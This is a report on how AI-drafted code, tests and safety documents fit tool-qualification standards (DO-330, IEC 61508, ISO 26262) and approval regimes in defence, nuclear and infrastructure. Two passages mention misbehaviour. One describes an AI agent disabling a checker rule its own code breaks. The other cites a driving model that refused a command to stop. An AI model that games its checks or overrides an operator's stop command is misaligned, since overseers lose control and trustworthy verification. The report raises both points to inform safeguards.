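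Limiting how many pages a reviewer checks each day is sensible, but there is hardly any direct evidence on such limits for AI-drafted safety work. Nobody can say how many pages are too many, and the number probably differs between a chapter on formatting and a fault tree. A team could find its own limit by planting errors in the drafts. If its engineers catch 80% of them at 30 pages a day and 50% at 100, the manager can see that the faster schedule raises the share of planted errors missed from 20% to 50%.

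## Tool qualification: when engineers may rely on a tool's output

Engineers have never read everything their tools produce. A compiler turns a brake controller's source code into many thousands of machine instructions, and hardly anyone reads them. Safety standards therefore set out when a team may rely on a tool's output and when it must first show that the tool is good enough, a process called tool qualification.

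Details vary between industries, but the common rule is that a tool needs qualification if its output replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody otherwise checks that output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing by a company that sells testing tools, quotes the aim of qualification from DO-178C, which is to ensure that the tool provides "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the activity it replaces. Compilers usually do not need qualification. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by a user group of the aviation standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, explains that tests of the finished program also check the compiler's work. A team that wanted to skip those tests would have to qualify the compiler.

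*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) takes a stricter view, that a regulatory agency should qualify any compiler before it is used for safety-critical code. In aviation, the company developing the aircraft's software has to justify its use of a tool separately for each project. A supplier therefore cannot sell a language model that is "DO-330 qualified" for every customer. Suppliers can sell a kit of test cases and documents, but customers still have to show that the tool works in their own setup.

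### DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification, and its companion DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) describes how to carry it out. Regulators accept this method on both sides of the Atlantic, under FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.) A team works through four questions:

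1. Does the team use the tool to meet one of DO-178C's objectives? If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Does somebody verify the output independently of the tool? If so, it needs no qualification. For a tool that checks something, this means doing the check again, not just reading the tool's report.
3. What harm could a mistake in the tool do?
   - **Criterion 1:** The output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
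   - **Criterion 2:** The tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping some other activity.
   - **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the team claims nothing beyond the check itself.
4. How critical is the software? Together with the criterion, this gives a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
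|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with another activity dropped (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with nothing else dropped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how the team uses its output. If the tool proves that no calculation in the code can overflow, and the team claims only that, criterion 3 applies, but criterion 2 applies if the team also leaves out the tests meant to provoke an overflow. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several filters to catch errors, and that the team removes one of them when criterion 2 applies.

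A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are TQL-5, a level that requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool.

### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508, the industrial standard, sorts software tools by where their output goes:

- **T1:** The output cannot reach the program that runs in the safety system. Examples are a text editor and a requirements tool that generates no code.
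- **T2:** The tool supports testing or verification, so it could miss a defect but could not create one.
- **T3:** The output contributes to the running program, directly or indirectly, as a compiler's does.

A team using a T2 or T3 tool needs documentation of how the tool behaves, and must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For a T3 tool, the team also needs evidence that the tool works as documented or, if there is none, effective measures against the faults the tool might cause.

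ISO 26262, for road vehicles, assigns each tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on its tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the tool's mistake would be prevented or caught, TD2 if there is medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Tools with TI1 or TD1 get TCL1 and need no qualification. The remaining TI2 tools get TCL2 if they are rated TD2 and TCL3 if they are rated TD3.

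A team can qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool with evidence from earlier use, an evaluation of how its developers work, tests of the tool itself, or proof that its developers followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two methods for the most serious hazards.

### The same model in four jobs

Suppose the brake controller's developers use one language model to draft code, generate tests, judge whether the tests passed and draft the safety argument. Engineers fully verify the code, but nobody checks the tests or the model's verdicts on them.

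| Use | DO-178C and DO-330 | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting code that engineers fully verify | Criterion 1, but no qualification needed | T3 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
| Generating tests | Criterion 3, so TQL-5 | T2 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| Judging whether tests passed | Criterion 3, so TQL-5 | T2 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| Drafting the safety argument | No DO-178C objective, so no qualification needed | T1 | Depends on who reviews the argument |

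The schemes differ in how they treat a model that drafts code. Under DO-178C and ISO 26262, a team that fully verifies the model's output does not need to qualify the model. Under IEC 61508, the model remains a T3 tool because its output still ends up in the controller, though the team can cite the verification as a measure against the model's faults. A programmer who accepts suggestions one line at a time might argue that the model is just a text editor, and so T1, but that would be hard to defend for a model that writes whole functions.

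Pothon's example of criterion 3 is a program that turns test cases into test procedures. Engineers can avoid qualifying the program if they review each test it generates. They could also avoid qualifying the model by reviewing every verdict, but then it would save them little work. If the team used the model's clean verdicts to justify cutting code reviews, criterion 2 would apply, which means TQL-4 for Level A or B software.

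These rules largely don't cover the safety argument. Writing one meets none of DO-178C's objectives, because safety assessment is part of the wider system process. IEC 61508 puts a model that drafts a hazard list in the same class as a text editor. ISO 26262 comes closest to covering this use, since it requires a hazard analysis and a safety case, and a missing hazard could leave a fault in the car. But a team can still claim TCL1 by arguing that the independent review of the safety case would catch the model's mistakes. The pump's automatic restart shows how weak that claim can be, because a reviewer has nothing to compare the list with.

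Tool qualification rules are strictest for tools whose mistakes a later test may expose, but almost absent where there is no later test. When committees wrote the rules, people drafted hazard analyses, and the standards relied on review to catch their mistakes. The gap could be closed without a new scheme, because a passage in DO-330 quoted by LDRA allows its use in other fields, including "safety assessment processes". Pothon says each field must first define its own criteria and levels. One criterion could be whether the tool might leave out a hazard.

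### What qualification requires of a tool

A team first writes tool operational requirements, which cover what it needs the tool to do, with what inputs and in what environment. For a program that converts design diagrams into source code, the developers also write down every translation rule, check the rules and test whether the program follows them. This supports only the narrow claim that whatever is in the diagram is in the code. A language model has no such list of rules, and nobody can say in advance what code it will write for "release the brake promptly if a wheel locks", partly because "promptly" is undefined.

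The team also needs to know how the tool fails. DO-330 requires an analysis of the tool's known problems at every qualification level. A compiler's maker might warn that version 7.2 gets 64-bit division wrong under one setting, so programmers can avoid that setting. A language model's system card may give error rates for types of task, but these rates do not show which of the controller's requirements the model will misread.

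Evidence about a tool applies to a specific version. A team may reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the version, requirements and environment are the same. After a change, the FAA expects an impact analysis, and EASA lists a new tool version among the changes that a team should assess. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* says that each new version of a language model needs requalification, which is slow and expensive.

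An ordinary tool may not need full retesting after every update. If an update changed only the layout of the tool's reports, the team can retest only the reports. IEC 61508 also allows a team to rely on evidence from the previous version if the new one is unlikely to contain significant new faults. But retraining changes a language model's internal numbers together, so nobody can easily show that any part of its behaviour stayed the same. The team would have to run all the tests again.

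Hosted models make this harder because the provider decides when to retire a version, as happened with GPT-4o at Idaho National Laboratory. Even TQL-5 requires a team to identify and archive the items under its control, and a team cannot archive a model that runs only on the provider's computers. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for carmakers that put general-purpose models in vehicles, because they have little control over a model's training and little access to its technical details. Running an open-weight model locally keeps the version from changing, but the requirements would still be missing.

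Repeatable behaviour matters because qualification relies on tests. If a conventional tool passes a test case today, it should pass the same case tomorrow. Suppose a language model gets one case wrong in 5% of runs. A single run will probably not show the error, and the team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Setting the model to always pick the most likely token removes most of this variation. Some may remain on a hosted service, because the computers can round intermediate results differently depending on which requests they process together.

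In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a presentation for the software company Astra Labs, Seres (2025) calls the DO-330 levels "currently not feasible for LLMs". This is hard to dispute for TQL-1 to TQL-4, since even TQL-4 needs requirements that describe every function in the tool. The claim is more debatable for TQL-5, which treats the tool as a black box. A team could freeze an open-weight model, require it to mark as failed every test log with a reading outside tolerance, and try it on 3,000 logs with known results. If the model made no mistakes, the team could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar logs was below 0.1%.

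A ten-line program can compare a reading with a tolerance, and an engineer can read the whole program. A language model would be more useful for results that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether a cockpit display looks right, but the team would also struggle to write a requirement to qualify it against.

### Using a model without qualifying it

The simplest workaround is to check everything the model produces. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a position paper from the defence and aerospace company Thales, accepts AI-drafted code if software engineers review it. It also accepts AI for writing requirements or validating them, but advises against using it for both. If an AI tool wrote the requirements, people or a sufficiently different tool should validate them, so that one flaw does not affect both steps.

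A tool still needs qualification if engineers check only a sample of its output, because a sample can easily miss a rare error, such as the single wrong leak rate in the reactor chapter.

A team can also put a qualified tool behind the unqualified one. Pothon lists what the team then has to consider:

- whether the checker covers every objective that applies to the output
- whether its setup matches the conditions of its qualification
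- whether one error could affect both tools, for example through a shared software library
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker

Coverage is often hard to achieve. A program that enforces coding rules can show that the model's code follows those rules, but not that it releases the brakes when a wheel locks. Interference is a greater concern with AI agents than with older tools, because an agent that can edit project files might switch off a rule that its own code breaks. The team should therefore prevent the agent from changing the checker's settings.

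The model could write a small comparison program to judge tests instead of giving the verdicts itself. Engineers would then review the program and qualify it at TQL-5. The program has a fixed version and always gives the same verdict for the same test results, and the team can keep using it after the provider retires the model.

The remaining option is to keep the model away from the evidence. It can explain unfamiliar code or find an old test report, while engineers write everything that goes into the record. This takes little extra work, but it depends on engineers following the rule, and nobody can see afterwards whether they did. An engineer who pastes two paragraphs from a chatbot into a test report has broken it. Seres proposes recording every item that AI generated and whether somebody has reviewed it. Astra Labs sells software for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the advice,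 but without such a record a reviewer can't tell which text needs the extra check.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The case for leaving the rules alone has a simple structure:

1. A team gets no credit for an unqualified tool's output until somebody has verified it.
2. No language model is qualified, so somebody has to verify whatever a model contributes.
3. Verification examines the code or document itself, so it works whoever or whatever wrote it.
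4. A model's errors therefore have no easier route into the aircraft than a programmer's.

This reasoning is strong for code. Reviews, static analysis and tests apply to every function, and software can measure how much of the code the tests ran. The same reasoning has applied to compilers for decades. It fails for the safety argument because the tool rules do not treat that argument as output that needs verifying. The reasoning also assumes that the team knows where it used a model.

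The claim that verification works regardless of who or what wrote the code is weakest when the same model also writes the tests. In Seres's example, a function converts a sensor reading into a temperature. A generated test passes the function a reading of 1,000 and compares the result with an expected temperature, which it gets by calling the same function. If the function returned zero for every reading, the test would still pass, and coverage software would count the lines as tested. DO-178C requires somebody to confirm that test procedures are correct, so a careful reviewer should catch this. A quicker check is to break the function on purpose and see whether the test fails.

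Critics of the existing rules can reply with an argument about that reviewer:

1. The exemption from qualification is justified only if people really verify the output.
2. Models can produce more text than people can check carefully, and fluent text gives few clues to its errors.
3. A review record shows that somebody carried out a review, but not how many errors they would have caught.
4. Teams will therefore claim the exemption for output that nobody has properly verified.

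The experiments on human reviewers support the second premise, though few of them involved safety engineers. With code, better models can make up for some loss of reviewers' attention, because the amount to review is limited by how many functions a system such as a brake controller needs. Suppose programmers writing those functions would make 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80, leaving 20. If a model made only 50 errors, the reviewers could catch 60% instead of 80% and still leave only 20. Tests would then catch some of the rest.

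Nothing limits the length of a hazard analysis, and reviewers verify it mostly by reading it. DO-178C sets no minimum detection rate for reviews, so if a careful reviewer and a hurried one submit equally complete records, an assessor could accept both. The critics are right about hazard analyses. For code, the defenders are largely right, as long as the expected test results come from the requirements and not from the model.

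### AI standards at the end of 2026

Thales wants a standard, modelled on ED-215, for qualifying AI engineering tools. It would cover the tools' accuracy, robustness and reliability, and ways to verify and trace their output. Most standards work on AI instead deals with AI inside the product.

In aviation, that work started with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021). It reviews what existing standards lack for aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning. Engineers can normally trace each piece of source code to a requirement, but they cannot do this for behaviour that a model has learned from data. The report covers AI in the product and sets no requirements.

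Its successor, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, also covers AI in the product. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, in software no more critical than Level C. A first ballot received about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The finished standard would not apply to conventional code that a language model wrote for a brake controller, because the controller would contain no machine learning.

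The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* deals mainly with the safety of AI in aviation systems. It also covers using AI to improve safety, which touches on AI as a tool, but the roadmap is a plan, not a method of compliance. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed AI specifications in November 2025. These concern machine-learning systems that assist people in aviation or work alongside them, so they too are mainly about AI in the product.

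For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, quote its scope as "AI elements within on-board vehicle systems", which again means the product. One chapter covers confidence in the software that developers use to build those AI elements, which is different from a language model that drafts ordinary code. Joyce and colleagues recommend ISO/PAS 8800 to other industries as an interim solution.

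Feakins and colleagues tried applying ISO/PAS 8800 to language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into steering and braking. They gave four models 30 commands each. Some of the models took many seconds to respond, and one refused an instruction to stop. They concluded that the standard's solutions were incomplete for such systems.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the clearest example of a document that covers both AI inside a safety function and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. It also covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It has separate usage levels for AI used only during development, such as a tool that helps to write a controller's code. But it is a technical report, so a supplier cannot be required to comply with it as they could with a standard.

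A joint ISO and IEC group has been turning that report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The group was still drafting it in 2025. It also covers both AI in the product and AI as an engineering tool, so it is the most likely place for a rule on models that draft hazard analyses.

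## Acceptance: who signs for AI-assisted work

After every tool and document has passed its checks, somebody still has to decide whether people may use the system. This decision is called acceptance, and the named person or body that makes it takes responsibility for a safety or security claim and for the risk that remains. For the brake controller, the acceptance authority signs a statement that the evidence is sufficient, and airlines may then carry passengers. If the brakes later fail, investigators know who judged the evidence sufficient.

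People who will have to answer for a failure have a reason to ask where the figures came from. But their signature guards against false assurance only if they can refuse to sign, and have the time and skill to know when they should. An official given one eight-hour day to review a 600-page safety case has 48 seconds a page. An official with a month but no training in fault trees is little better able to judge it, and an expert whose manager has already announced the delivery date will find it hard to refuse.

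*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that organisations often add a person to an AI system as a "liability sink". That person takes the blame for errors that may be hard to explain or even to spot. Somebody who signs an AI-drafted safety case without the means to check it is in the same position.

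### Approval in the UK Ministry of Defence

Britain's defence directive on AI is unusually clear about disclosure. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), any document or image that people made with the help of AI must say so. If the risk is high, whoever owns the risk of a decision based on the document should also be able to learn how the AI was developed, used and assured. ("Must" is an obligation in the directive, and "should" is weaker.)

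The directive exempts common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where the material they produce carries little risk. A canteen rota tidied with Copilot therefore needs no label, but a hazard list for an ammunition store presumably would. Somebody has to judge the risk of each document, and a busy author may not think to do so.

Each use of AI gets a risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be. The most serious cases can go to ministers. Each major defence organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system passes from development to operations, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Executive boards send a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior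 civil servants.

Several of these people can refuse approval. Projects must stop safely if, for example, severe harm is already occurring, and they must not adopt AI where nobody can assure it well enough. The new posts mainly concern ethical risk and do not replace the people who already own safety risks.

The rating system is less reliable for AI-drafted work because it measures the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". Suppose a team rates its AI-drafted threat assessments as high risk, then adds an expert review, and the rating falls to medium. A less senior person may now be able to approve the tool, on the assumption that the reviewers catch its errors. Before lowering the rating, the team could test that assumption by planting errors in the drafts and checking whether the reviewers find them.

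JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, extra checks by a relevant expert when AI supports important or risky decisions. It has no general rule that another team must be able to rerun the model and get the same result. If an expert reviews a draft, an auditor can confirm that the review took place but may be unable to recreate the draft.

### Risk acceptance in the US military

MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the US military's system safety standard, combines the severity of a hazard with its probability to give a risk level. Pentagon acquisition rules then determine who may accept it:

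- **High:** the senior acquisition official of the service, such as the Army
- **Serious:** the executive in charge of a group of programmes
- **Medium or low:** the manager of the programme

A representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The soldiers who will ride in a vehicle are therefore represented in the decision, although programme staff write most of the documents.

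Under this scheme, a made-up number can change who signs. On the standard's example scale, a hazard is "improbable" if the chance of it occurring during an item's life is below one in a million, and "remote" if the chance is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A catastrophic hazard is a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. If the data for a catastrophic hazard in a vehicle's brakes support a probability of three in a million, the executive has to decide whether to accept the risk, with the users' agreement. If a language model writes "0.8 in a million" and nobody checks it, the programme manager can accept the risk alone.

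MIL-STD-882E handles missing software work better. If a team has not specified or completed the analysis and testing for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager can then pay for the work or ask the senior acquisition official to accept the risk. This rule is good because it makes missing evidence visible and awkward, but it fails if a language model fills in the test record and the work looks complete. The standard was written before language models and does not require anyone to disclose that one drafted a hazard analysis.

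Those who accept risk also depend on people who produce independent evidence. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees the military's operational testing from 94 staff to 46. The office reviews whether tests are realistic and reports the results to Congress, though it does not accept risks itself. With about half the staff, it has less time to examine test plans.

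In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not behave quite as intended). He called for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. That leaves very little time to repeat the tests on a tool that helps write safety evidence. The hazard and acceptance rules still apply, but programme managers now work under a policy that treats delay as a risk.

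In Europe, each country still decides for itself whether to accept a military system. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025, but the paper's advice does not give anyone the power to reject a system.

### Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are starting to use AI to help review applications, while applicants use it to write them. In *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, Flanders lists reviewing licence renewals and power increases at existing plants, writing first drafts of documents and preparing for inspections among the uses that the agency is introducing or developing. In September 2025 the NRC also planned to test AI agents and to extend AI to "acceptance reviews", which check only whether an application is complete enough for a full review to begin.

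The agency's first tool of this kind was SimplifAI, a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and uses NRC documents to answer questions. It is one of four entries in the NRC's public inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, which states that AI is not a substitute for "professional judgment or legal interpretation". The agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that staff had combined many uses into these four entries and that most were still pilots. An applicant therefore cannot learn from the inventory whether AI was used in a particular review.

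The NRC does not regulate AI as a technology in its own right. It looks at how people use AI within activities that it already regulates, and its own analysis found the existing rules generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clearer guidance. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), the agency was considering a single guide for its staff and for licence applicants. (Anyone looking for the current rules should also search for "Super Intelligence", which the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gives as the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order in September.)

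The older rules already make the applicant responsible for a reactor application, which is submitted under oath and must be complete and accurate in all material respects. If a tool copies a leak rate wrongly, the applicant is as responsible as if an engineer had mistyped it. The same holds for the Energy Department's planned AI agent, which will judge whether documents are ready to submit, because a person still has to sign regardless of the agent's conclusion. The blog post *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* calls that plan "probably fine" but calls for more attention to it.

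AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* starts from the same principle, that operators must show they can control a plant's risks and must take responsibility for them. It concludes that governments should ban generative AI from the process because the tools make too many mistakes. The principle alone does not justify a ban, since an operator can take responsibility for a draft that its engineers have thoroughly checked. A ban would make sense if such checks usually failed, but nobody has measured how often they fail for nuclear documents.

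The NRC can refuse a licence, but it may not have enough experienced reviewers in future. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. Crowell feared that the agency would ask the remaining staff to do more than they could.

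AI could save these reviewers time. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, wants success to mean that a reviewer finds relevant information faster or that a new employee can draw on decades of the agency's knowledge, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. That would help, but a reviewer could find an old report quickly and still not know that its test was too easy, which the departing experts were the most likely to know.

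In Britain, a nuclear operator has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and ONR can withhold permission. Adelard's report is advice to ONR and sets no rules. It is mostly about AI in plant systems, but Adelard also mentions writing safety cases as a possible use of AI and warns that language models produce "plausible yet wrong" text. Adelard considers AI easier to justify in design and maintenance, where engineers may have time to verify its output before anybody relies on it.

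Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, but an operator may still justify using one if it removes more risk than it adds. By this reasoning, an operator could defend using a model to look for extra hazards after the engineers have finished their own search. Replacing the engineers' search with the model's would be harder to defend, because the operator would have to show that the model misses no more hazards than the engineers would.

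In British nuclear practice, a computer-based system is expected to have both evidence that its developers followed good practice at every stage and an independent assessment of the result. Adelard notes that good practice for AI is hard to define and quickly goes out of date. It also asks developers to keep exact records of data, models and settings so that others can reproduce the final system. An operator could keep similar records for a drafting tool by storing the model version, prompts and source documents together.

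### Control systems and security approvals

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers that open valves and start motors. In December 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA and partner agencies in countries including Australia and the UK published joint guidance on adding AI to these systems. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers which products contain AI, to keep people responsible for safety, and to make sure a plant can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

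The guidance is voluntary, so the plant's owner is the one who can refuse. The guidance would help the water company if a supplier offered an AI system to control the pump. It would help much less if the supplier used AI to write the pump's hazard analysis, because then no AI runs at the waterworks and the omission of the restart hazard appears only in the paperwork.

US government computer systems have a formal signer, the authorising official. Under the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, this senior official reads a security plan, an independent assessment and a list of unsolved problems, then decides whether the system may operate. The official can delegate much of the preparation but not the decision.

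A security plan may describe around 300 controls, such as "Administrators review all user accounts every three months". Staff used to spend months writing these descriptions, and several companies now sell AI tools that draft them. Assessors are supposed to examine records, interview staff and test the system, so a careful assessor would ask for the last four account reviews. If the assessor only reads the plan, the official who signs receives a plan and a matching assessment report, but no evidence that anyone reviewed the accounts.

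One remedy is to replace the prose with checks that a computer can repeat. FedRAMP, which handles security approvals of cloud services for US agencies, began testing such a process in 2025. For example, a script can list every account without two-step login, and an assessor can rerun it later. Such checks are less useful for controls that depend on judgement, such as staff recognising an attack.

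The Pentagon has also considered using AI to help approve software. In 2025 Katie Arrington, who was then performing the duties of its chief information officer, described a plan for AI tools to review suppliers' security documents so that software could get provisional approval sooner. If suppliers use similar models to write those documents, both sets of tools may miss the same problems.

### The EU AI Act

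The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk when they are used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Suppliers of a high-risk system will have to document it and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Overseers must be able to disregard the system's output or stop it, and the Act names automation bias as something they should be aware of. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements come closer than most to meeting the conditions for a meaningful signature, although the Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs.

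They apply to AI that helps protect a plant while it runs. A model that monitors water pressure could be covered, but one that drafts a pump's hazard analysis normally would not be, since it is not a component of the waterworks. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

### An engineer's seal

In the United States, licensed engineers put a personal seal on drawings and reports for many projects, such as bridges and water systems. State laws generally allow this only if the engineer was in "responsible charge", which means directing the work and knowing it well enough to answer for it. An engineer who seals unsafe plans can lose their licence.

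In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used one AI tool to draft a report on groundwater pollution and another to prepare design drawings. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only glanced at the drawings, which had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required.

The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the drawings, and had acted wrongly by putting the client's confidential information into a public tool without permission. It did not object to the use of AI as such, and it saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

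Its opinions are ethical guidance and do not bind courts or licensing boards. The reasoning on review is convincing, but the view on disclosure is harder to accept for safety work, because a colleague checking the drawings would look for different mistakes if a model had produced them, such as a reference to a clause that does not exist.

### Disclosure, evidence and the power to refuse

The table compares how these regimes treat a document that somebody drafted with AI, except where it mentions AI inside a system.

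| Regime | Must people disclose AI use? | Must others be able to reproduce the evidence? | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence (JSP 936) | Yes, except for low-risk office work | No general duty, but yearly statements need auditable evidence | The approver for the risk rating, up to ministers |
| US defence (MIL-STD-882E) | No | No, but teams must record hazards and risk decisions | The official for the risk level, and user representatives for high and serious risks |
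| US nuclear licensing | The NRC's general position on AI mentions no such duty | No AI-specific rule, but the information must be complete and accurate | The NRC |
| UK nuclear licensing | Adelard's advice sets no such duty | Adelard recommends it for AI inside plant systems | The operator and ONR |
| Operational technology (CISA and partners) | Operators should ask suppliers about AI in products | No binding rule | The plant's owner or operator |
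| US government computer systems | No general duty | Assessors can repeat tests, but not interviews | The authorising official |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in infrastructure | Suppliers must document the AI system | Suppliers must provide for logs, which need not allow an exact rerun | Human overseers and national authorities |
| US engineer's seal | Only if a contract or local rule requires it | No general rule, but the engineer must be able to answer for the work | The engineer |

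Every regime has someone who can refuse to accept the work, but only the British defence directive clearly requires a label on an AI-assisted document. A label takes almost no effort to add and shows the signer which parts need a closer look. Labels will become less useful as AI use spreads, because they can't distinguish between documents when every document has one. A record of which sections a model drafted, and which an engineer checked against a source, would remain useful.

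### Faster approval and lower thresholds

People who want faster approval have a serious case. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts the seven years and $500 million spent on an earlier approval for NuScale, which designs small reactors, with a goal of 18 months and $10 million. The 18-month target comes from a 2025 presidential order. The comparison overstates the possible time saving, because the NRC's formal review of NuScale's design took about three and a half years, ending in August 2020, and the rest of the time presumably went on earlier preparation. Meeting the target would still mean cutting the review time by more than half.

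Dave's team also analysed more than 1,200 documents from the files of advanced reactor projects, and found that exchanges of information, including formal questions and audits, dominate the dealings between the NRC and applicants. AI could shorten these exchanges by finding gaps in an application before the applicant submits it. But the document count does not show how much of this work is clerical.

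Slow approval can also be dangerous. A government department that waits a year for permission to install new software may spend that year running an old version with known flaws. In June 2026 Sall said that AI was already shortening the NRC's reviews, and *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a saving of months. To know whether this was a pure gain, the agency would also have to measure whether reviewers still found as many errors.

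Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that urgency lowers the level of safety people demand. They write mainly about general-purpose AI models in military systems, but their argument also applies to approving other safety-critical work. They build on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. In their account of Starr, a risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act and below which society may accept the risk. Engineers can estimate the risk, but setting the threshold is a public decision because it depends on what people value.

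Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over this decision by invoking an arms race with China. If losing the race is the greatest danger, almost any other risk looks acceptable. They point out that the United States developed its strict nuclear thresholds during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union and did not abandon them under that pressure. They also expect lower military standards to spread to civilian systems, since each field borrows from the other. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) extends the criticism to nuclear regulation and AI's demand for electricity.

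Thresholds must also be copied carefully. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. In the passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, his lower design target appears both as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person a year and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. The second figure equals 10⁻⁷ deaths per person a year, ten times the first. A team would have to find out which he meant before putting either one into a requirement.

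Supporters of speed can point out that elected politicians are behind much of it, which weakens the claim that technologists alone are setting the thresholds. A president signed the order with the 18-month limit, and Congress told the NRC in 2024 to work more efficiently. But setting a deadline doesn't decide how much risk to accept, and nobody voted on how many more errors would be acceptable in return for a shorter review.

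They can also say that faster review does not change the thresholds. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from Energy Department and military reactor projects. Opponents feared lower standards, but the agency replied that it would still review each application independently and that applicants must meet the same requirements, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. At the May hearing the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had promised no "rubber-stamping", but he did not directly answer questions about how the agency would judge whether the data were valid.

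More unsafe designs can get through even if the written requirements stay the same. Suppose ten of every hundred applications contain an error serious enough to justify refusal. Reviewers who catch nine of the ten let one through. If a shorter schedule or a loss of experts means they catch only six, four get through. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore right that urgency can reduce safety, even where officials sincerely intend to keep the threshold.

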